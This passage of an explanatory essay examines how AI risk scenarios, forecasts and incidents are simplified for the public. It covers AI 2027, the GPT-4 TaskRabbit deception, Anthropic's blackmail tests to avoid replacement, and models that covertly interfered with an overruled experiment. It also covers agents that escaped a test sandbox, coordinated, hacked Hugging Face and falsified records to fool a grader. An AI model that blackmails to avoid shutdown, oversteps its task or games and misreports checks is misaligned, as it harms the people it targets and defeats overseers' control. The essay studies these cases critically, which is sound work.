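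The replacement test can show which of the story's details matter. When the video makers AI in Context retold the story in 40 minutes, they dropped the separate waves of the pandemic, as they explain in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This was harmless because nothing else in the story depends on the number of waves. It is less clear that a writer could add another AI as smart as Sable, since the story has only one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, partly by observing that AlphaGo and ChatGPT had almost no equals when they appeared. They also argue that a small lead can matter enormously, much as a small difference does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to 13% of its size after a hundred rounds, but if each produces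 1.02, it grows sevenfold.

In November 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so neither company had the only AI that capable. Leonard Dung suggested that if several systems are about equally capable, some of them might restrain the others. Yudkowsky and Soares would need an argument that the rivals wouldn't protect people either. A story can reasonably include only one powerful AI if it is about how an AI might escape its makers, but not if it is meant to show that the AI would win.

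Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that stories take the place of evidence throughout the book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They point out that the main chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on a fictional AI called Mink, but cites almost no research on real models. Developers made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing faults and correcting them. Barnett and colleagues expect this to keep working, because there is a wide range between an AI that anyone can switch off and one that can defeat everybody. Microsoft's power falls within that range, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it can't take over the world.

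Yudkowsky and Soares address gradual progress in one of the alternative openings on their website, which contains no breakthrough. AI systems spread through the economy, people find a workaround for each fault, and things go mostly well until, one Tuesday, the systems have become strong enough to win if they act together. Every workaround has to keep working after that day, and nobody could test whether it would. Clara Collier criticised the book in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she withdrew a more extreme version of her objection but maintained that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first general AI and everything before it. She may well be right about Sable, but the Tuesday version needs no such break in ability. It does require that correcting the earlier faults prepares people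 poorly for the later ones.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. When AI models left their testing environments that summer, people noticed and remained in charge, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI had years of practice at correcting its models and still produced one in September that it judged unfit to release. The lack of evidence could be explained by the danger appearing only in very capable systems, since it then couldn't leave much evidence in weaker ones. But a false theory could be defended the same way, so this explanation doesn't justify the certainty of the book's title.

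### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim for *AI 2027* than Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote their story to illustrate an argument. *AI 2027* was its five authors' best guess about the future, and they gave predictive accuracy as their goal. They tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over the work of AI research, and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to make its systems safer and people keep control.

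They also stressed that they were depicting one of many possible futures. In November 2025, to prevent a common misunderstanding, they added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level general AI, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, 2030 8%, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, which the scenario dates to March 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which worked with them on the timelines, expected that milestone to take about three times as long as the authors did.

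Most readers will take a title with a year in it as a prediction about that year, and the note came seven months after publication. The authors argue in their defence that vague claims about the future are useless, and that concrete ones let people find out later who was right. They have followed through by publicly grading their own predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something due in ten months would take about fifteen. With a different averaging method, which counts all fifteen individual predictions equally, the figure is 75%. Seven of those predictions concerned computing power.

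Their later forecasts moved a good deal.

| Date in 2026 | Pace compared with the scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% | Full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April | – | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August | 70–90% | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November | Five months ahead in AI-driven acceleration | Superhuman AI researcher: probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

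The August figure comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the scenario had been right about early 2026, which it titled "Coding Automation", and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. The scenario also said China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of the year, but China had not done so. Their least accurate prediction was how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by February its lead was about two months at most.

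The November revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

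This is a large revision to base mostly on one report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this tells us much about superintelligence. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to excel at everything else, and METR didn't examine the step from one to the other. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but is unsure how serious it is. The forecasters allow for some difficulty by giving the later milestone a lower probability than the earlier one, but Tadepalli still thinks superintelligence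 in 2027 is unlikely.

The scenario has been a useful guide to whether AI could soon take over much of the work of AI research. But its record gives almost no support to either ending, because both follow from the same early chapters. A reader impressed by the forecast about coding may trust the extinction ending more, but has no more reason to than another reader has to trust the slowdown ending. Future forecasts may also be harder to grade, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are both increasing and becoming harder to measure.

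### A normal technology, an illusion and a fairy tale

Reassuring accounts of the future seldom have a plot, so the conjunction fallacy does little to make them seem more likely. They usually depend on one premise of the argument about AI risk being false. As the earlier example with invented numbers showed, wrongly claiming that something will never happen can do more damage than wrongly claiming that it certainly will.

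The most careful of these stories is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect that people will adopt it gradually and can keep control of it by familiar means. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the spread of those products through society, and he stresses the big gap between models and products. The essay's outline calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, as the main defence against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become very capable, but they reject the inference that this will give it overwhelming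 power, and they doubt that efforts to control it will fail.

The proofs of November 2026 don't refute this, because a theorem is an invention and the essay is mostly about what happens after invention. The speed of adoption is a better test. Adoption has been fast in software, and Anthropic's annual revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the August update from Lifland and colleagues. Hospitals and courts may take much longer. It is hard to know what would count against the thesis as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who came to favor their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't turn anyone against it. They also describe their worldview as almost tautological. Barnett and colleagues accused Yudkowsky and Soares of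 holding a theory that no observation could disprove, and a milder version of that complaint applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis.

Critics have also disputed the inference that a technology with gradual effects must be a normal one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035 but argues that AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology. A Jotwell review admires "normal technology" as a catchphrase but predicts that people will misinterpret it. Someone who hears only the title may well conclude, wrongly, that Narayanan and Kapoor expect little to happen.

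Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy at Georgia Tech, argues in his Journal of Cyber Policy article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI is an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the work, lists three fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, that it would have humanlike goals and an urge to preserve itself, and that its superior calculation would give it power.

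Mueller's second point is a good objection to many popular stories, in which the machine is proud or afraid, but a weaker objection to the argument behind them. The agent in the coin experiment had no humanlike desires and still went to the wrong place, and an AI system with a task to finish has some reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it minds. The argument also does not require general intelligence in Mueller's sense, since large numbers of less capable systems might be enough. His third point, about whether calculation brings power, remains open. The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems can get into computers without permission, which gives them some power but far less than they would need to rule the world.

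Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes popular books about technology and work, responded to the Anthropic employees' warnings of September 2026 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He claims that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that it may be impossible. He regards the idea that AI will improve itself until it becomes superintelligent as a science-fiction trope from the 1960s. He therefore rejects the argument's first premise, or at least its application to today's companies.

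Two months later METR estimated that AI was already responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's work. So it is no longer fair to call self-improvement a mere trope, at least in the modest sense of AI helping people build better AI. METR didn't examine whether this process leads to superintelligence, so Newport could still be right about that, but he is wrong to present a disputed premise as settled. Recent experience should also make confident sceptics more cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world politics, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader of Newport's earlier *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*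 also remarked that even if language models do reach a limit, researchers will look for something else.

The second half of Newport's title refers to an argument that doesn't depend on any of this. He thinks people who believe they are in a race for humanity's future become careless about the damage they do on the way. His example is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He blames OpenAI, which he says released experimental agents with too few restrictions because it wanted to do well on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Summarising his essay as "Professor says AI fears are a fairy tale" would leave out the harm he wants governments to prevent.

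### What takeover stories leave out

In Sable's story and in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the danger comes from an AI that turns against people. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written widely about science, thinks this emphasis has led many people astray (*ASI existential risk*, 2025). He thinks the underlying danger is the power that a superhuman AI would give to anyone who used it, so people who dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible are mistaken.

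Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult that asks an AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan, recruited trained scientists, and in the 1990s police found it had enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The AI only has to be helpful and needs no aims of its own. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but others can undo the training, and some governments and armies won't want a model that withholds dangerous truths. More generally, Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, AI that speeds up science might find it centuries early.

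Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have coped with most dangerous inventions as problems arose and could do so again, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He answers that coping takes time, and that even experts can fail to foresee a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But we can't infer from one admiral's mistake how fast AI will produce new weapons, and the reply that societies can cope seems strong if progress is gradual.

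Nielsen's claim about why people dismiss the risk is a plausible guess, but he offers no survey to support it. It fits some readers, such as one who commented on Newport's essay that the new warnings never explain how an AI without a body would kill everyone. It only partly fits Newport, who rejects superintelligence but still worries about reckless experiments. To illustrate the logical mistake with invented numbers, suppose a rogue AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and human misuse of AI independently has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 14.5%. Someone who becomes convinced that rogue AI is impossible should lower the total to 10%, but will lower it to zero if they have only ever heard about rogue AI.

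Takeover stories also leave out futures in which people lose control without being attacked. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in *What Failure Looks Like* how societies might hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, until people could no longer steer society toward what they cared about. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends this to the economy, culture and the state, all of which may serve people less well once AI makes people unnecessary. Losses in one area also weaken resistance in another. For instance, citizens who have lost their wages have less money to spend on political campaigns, and may get their news from the systems that replaced them.

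Obedient AI advisers would probably warn their owners in time, but a warning isn't enough if each company expects to lose customers to competitors by keeping its human staff. The process also has no obvious climax, which helps to explain why storytellers neglect it. It is possible to fear both kinds of future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

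A takeover story can leave out cults and unemployment without being a myth if its purpose is to explain how an AI could escape its makers' control. Neither is needed to answer that question. The omission matters if readers use the story to estimate the total risk from AI, because their estimate will leave out whole categories of danger.

How much readers lose by hearing only one story depends on the remedy they are considering. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that restricts research on superintelligence. Such a treaty would also delay any recipe for ruin that only a superhuman AI could find, so a voter who supports it after reading about Sable loses little by not hearing about the cult in Nielsen's scenario. Someone deciding which safety research to fund loses more, because making an AI faithful to its user does not stop a murderous user. Nielsen also argues that much of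 this research hastens the arrival of dangerous abilities. Neither the treaty nor the research would stop a company from replacing its staff with the obedient systems it can already buy.

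## Experiments and incidents as retold to the public

Readers know that Sable and OpenBrain are fictional. A story about an experiment or an accident is more persuasive because it is presented as true. Usually something did happen, but retellings tend to omit what people asked the system to do, which choices they left it, and how many times they tried.

A single genuine case is enough to show that an AI system can do a certain thing, but it is almost no evidence of how often systems will do it in ordinary use. These two questions are easy to confuse, and the conditions of the experiment or incident matter to both. A retelling that omits the conditions may therefore be a caricature of what systems can do and a myth about how often they will do it.

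### The TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, had tested whether an early version could acquire resources, copy itself and keep itself running. In one test the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

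In the popular version, GPT-4 hired a worker and pretended to be nearly blind to get past a security check. The worker and the false excuse were real, but the model could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results. In June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through ARC's fuller account and pointed out that the idea of using TaskRabbit had also come from a person. The model seems to have come up with the excuse itself. The system card presents the exchange as an illustration, without giving a rate for such behavior. It also reports that ARC found the model ineffective at the larger task of surviving and copying itself, which the retellings seldom mentioned.

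Suppose the target question is whether a language model can tell a person something false because the falsehood helps with a task. If we put the researcher back into the story, the answer is still yes, so the popular version is a caricature. If the question is whether the GPT-4 of 2023 could go out and hire people by itself, putting the researcher back changes the answer, and the same version is a myth. (AI agents have since learned to use browsers without a researcher's help, so people who believed the story in 2023 were right about the future for a bad reason.)

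### The drone that killed nobody

Two months later Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. A drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. The operator sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The society included the story in its conference summary, and newspapers around the world reported it.

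In early June, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. Many of the journalists had accurately repeated a source that was wrong.

The story illustrates outer misalignment rather well, because designers who forbid one bad strategy may leave another open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes three out of ten. An obedient drone scores 70, and a drone without an operator scores 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator brings the second score down to 50, so obedience now scores higher. But a drone that cuts off the radio still scores 100.

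The arithmetic shows that these strategies would score well, but not that a drone would find them. A system that learns by trial and error would have to attack the operator at least once during training, which it can't do if the programmers left the operator out of the simulation. Without that experience, it would need to know enough about the world to work out that it could kill the operator and that doing so would stop the vetoes. A real experiment could have shown that a system had worked this out. Hamilton said the outcome was plausible even without an experiment, and perhaps it was, but readers who hear of a simulation will think someone tested it.

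### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled email for a fictional firm (called Summit Bridge in the original demonstration). In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs.

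Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also ruled out the obvious alternatives: Johnson's colleagues had already tried to change his mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and the people next in line for Johnson's job agreed with him. The researchers explained that forcing a choice makes it easier to compare different models.

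They also varied the conditions, and the rates changed a good deal.

| What the model faced | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict of goals | 96% | 80% |
| Replacement only | 86% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that without a threat or a conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed Johnson, even though the affair was still in the inbox. When both were present, explicitly telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is a large improvement but still a poor result for such a plain instruction.

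The popular claim is that AI will blackmail people to avoid being switched off, often accompanied by the 96% figure. Even a short account can be more accurate. Fortune (2025), for example, reported Anthropic's statement that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options.

To get from the experiment to ordinary use, one needs two numbers:

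rate in use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The 96% is an estimate of how often the model resorts to blackmail in a situation that the researchers had adjusted until the rate was high. They didn't measure how often such situations arise. If one session in ten million puts an AI agent in a comparable situation, someone who reads 96% as the chance that their own assistant will blackmail them is wrong by a factor of ten million. But if people also run a billion sessions a day, this kind of situation alone would lead to 96 cases of blackmail a day, so the fact that the test was contrived is not much of a reason to stop worrying.

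An experiment by Anthropic gives some evidence against another reassuring reply, that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and ran the scenario 500 times. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real (21.4% of the total), and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test (64.8% of the total). If it had been playing along, it would be expected to blackmail him more often when it called the situation a test. However, what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour, and Anthropic drew no firm conclusion.

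The same figures also put the overall blackmail rate with the notice between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model did not commit itself. Without the notice, the rate was at least 86%. The notice added one paragraph to the prompt and removed most of the blackmail, so it is hard to regard 96% as a fixed property of the model.

### Why it happened, and whether it is solved

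Anthropic took most of a year to publish an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it arose mainly because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools such as an email account. They think that in the test the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail, improved the models' behaviour. Training on a large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude, cut one model's blackmail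 rate from 65% to 19%.

According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, this problem "is now considered solved" because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had got full marks in the test. The marks are real, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios much like the test improved its score without improving its behaviour in broader checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Anthropic did not use such scenarios to train the later models, so their scores are better evidence, and their behaviour did improve more generally. But "solved" is a myth if it means that AI agents can now be left unsupervised with a company's email.

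In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models and found several. In one scenario, a project leader has decided to go ahead with an experiment despite an AI research assistant's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs.

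Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, though a newspaper could easily present them as a ranking of how treacherous the models are. The researchers had adapted the scenario to some of the models, and 20 runs are too few to support a ranking. By the kind of statistical interval they use, 11 concealments in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a model with none in 20 could still have a true rate of 16%.

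In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments, but Lynch and colleagues mention a later case. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is good evidence that an agent can try to coerce someone in real life, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

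### The models that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

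Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. For these tests it had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off filters that it uses in its public products. The models were supposed to work in a closed environment, but they got out and, according to OpenAI's first account, attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

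Two popular versions of the Hugging Face hack appeared almost at once. In one, OpenAI's AI had gone rogue. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to the company, although its statement does not use it. The Associated Press remarked, in a line that Newport quotes, that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", referring to the director of *The Terminator*. The other version was soothing. According to Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the models had pursued the goal that people gave them, in ways that nobody anticipated. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said more bluntly that "it was asked to do something, and it did it."

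More detailed reports came out on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions had been clear. Each agent was to attack its target through one specified weakness, and the instructions warned that any other approach would fail. No one had asked the agents to break into another company.

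Many of the tasks were impossible, however. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave one another messages, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had found those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader, and less for the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its grader made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

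OpenAI's July statement had therefore simplified the motive, presumably because the company didn't know more yet. The correction has no bearing on whether AI agents can break into a company, but it matters a great deal to whether these agents would have stopped once they had the answers, because they already had them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own. In that sense the alarming headline was right. The revolt that *The Terminator* brings to mind is a poor fit for the evidence. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer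 of private data.

The soothing version, in which the models merely did as they were told, is also a poor guide to what to do. It implies that the remedy is to give them different instructions, as with the manager of the paperclip factory, but the instructions already ruled out what the agents did. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some of the blame from the company, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. He is right about the safeguards, but METR's findings count against his view that the AI had followed specific instructions.

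OpenAI listed both technical and human causes for the breach. Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. The company believes its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what that meant. A reader told only that "it went rogue" or "it did as it was asked" would miss most of these causes.

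Accurate figures can also make the agents look almost unanimous or almost innocent. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, 700 attackers would be 3.5%. That low figure isn't evidence of restraint, because most agents never found the message board. The 90% figure describes agents that had already spent hours alongside others that were cheating.

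Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate, which it has not published, can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so for a company that gives the same model other tools and instructions.

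METR was open about the limits of its evidence. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them.

### What the apes did

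People who retell these incidents say that GPT-4 "lied" to the worker, Claude "wanted" to survive, and OpenAI's agents "schemed". These words come naturally, and they are one of the main ways results become exaggerated as people pass them on.

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had coined a word, but she may just have seen water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn language, until he studied video recordings and found that Nim was largely repeating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and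 colleagues think that researchers studying scheming risk the same mistakes by attributing human traits to AI too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they are looking for.

The TaskRabbit story fits this description almost perfectly, including the human whose help is left out. The blackmail tests fit it less well. Researchers ran each model 100 times and included a control condition, in which they removed the motive and the behaviour disappeared. The early ape research lacked this sort of check. One can object that the scenario was artificial, but Anthropic did not rely on a single striking anecdote.

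A defender of the research can also reply that the stakes differ. If Washoe's admirers were wrong about the swan, their mistake caused little more than embarrassment. The agents of July 2026 got into Hugging Face's servers, whether or not "scheming" is the right word for what they were doing. A laboratory that waited for a settled theory before investigating such behaviour would learn about it only after it had harmed someone.

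The comparison seems strongest in explaining why the models behave as they do. In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues explained the blackmail as the model continuing a familiar kind of story, rather than as a will to survive, which had been a tempting explanation in 2025. Their account has something in common with what Terrace saw on his tapes.

### Words with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine terms that have both an everyday meaning and a narrow technical one, such as "hallucination", "reasoning", "introspection" and "agent". They coin "glosslighting" for using such a term to evoke its everyday associations while keeping the technical definition in reserve in case someone objects. For example, the researchers who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether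 the model was really reasoning, but stated in their paper's title that the method elicits reasoning.

For LaCroix and colleagues, a use of language can count as strategic without any intention to deceive, if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. This criterion is broad. Physicists also gave "work" and "force" narrow meanings, but they draw little criticism for it, presumably because hardly anyone decides whether to buy, fund or fear something because of the word "force". The criticism also applies to comforting words. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but a developer may mean a good score on a few measurable substitutes, as the report that the blackmail problem was solved illustrates.

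People other than company publicists feel this temptation too. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare it to seeing faces in clouds, and say people perceive a mind behind fluent text because, until recently, only minds produced it. Grammar may contribute, since the phrase "ChatGPT says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. They recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it, and judging those claims one capacity at a time, without concluding that every psychological description of an AI system is wrong.

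Researchers can also mislead themselves. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, quotes an old complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who label part of a program "understand". McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Turner extends the complaint to "agent", "reward" and "power-seeking", though he accepts that some of these terms are useful.

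McDermott's suggestion is a version of the replacement test, and its result varies from word to word. In the full human sense, "lied" means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead. In a thinner sense, it means that GPT-4 wrote that it needed an excuse and then produced a false statement that suited its task. The word does no harm if the question is whether people can rely on what an AI agent tells them, because the thinner description leads to the same answer, but it does harm if the question is whether the machine has a conscience to appeal to.

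"Wanted to survive" is a worse explanation. It predicts the blackmail well enough, but in another of Anthropic's tests, models leaked confidential documents to a rival firm even though the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace them, so a threat to the model wasn't necessary for misbehaviour. Like the story of a computer that is terrified of death, the phrase also suggests the wrong fix, since Kutasov and colleagues got results from better stories and from examples that explained the reasons for behaving well. "It wanted to survive" is a tolerable caricature when deciding whether to give an AI unsupervised access to a company's email, but it becomes a myth when used to decide how to train the next model.

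Whether "schemed" is a fair description depends largely on whom the agent meant to deceive. More than 7% of the transcripts METR examined, most or all of them from small trials, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying records concerned the automatic grader, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If a news story said the agents were covering their tracks, as it naturally might, readers would be likely to assume they were hiding from people. The rarity of that motive is some relief, but a record falsified to fool a grader will also mislead a human reader.

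Plain mechanical language can mislead too. A writer avoiding all words for mental states might say that a fault in OpenAI's test software led to unauthorised access at another company. This omits that many agents had written, before joining the attack, that it was outside their task or unethical. An ordinary bug doesn't produce such objections, and engineers who thought they were dealing with one would repair the software without changing the agents' training.

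### A finding that carries its condition

Some results are harder to distort in retelling because the condition they depend on is part of the finding. After the incident, OpenAI looked at which ExploitGym tasks had come up on the agents' message board. The full set of 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved until then. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

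"AI agents that can't solve a task may look for a way to cheat" is short enough for a headline, needs no number, and is more careful than "AI agents cheat on their tests." It is also more useful to people who run such agents, who can check for impossible tasks beforehand. Developers can reward a model for reporting an impossible task or stopping safely, which OpenAI is now doing more widely. The figures don't show how many agents given impossible tasks never tried to cheat. Estimating how often this will happen at work would also require knowing how often people give agents such tasks.

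## Short messages in policy and law

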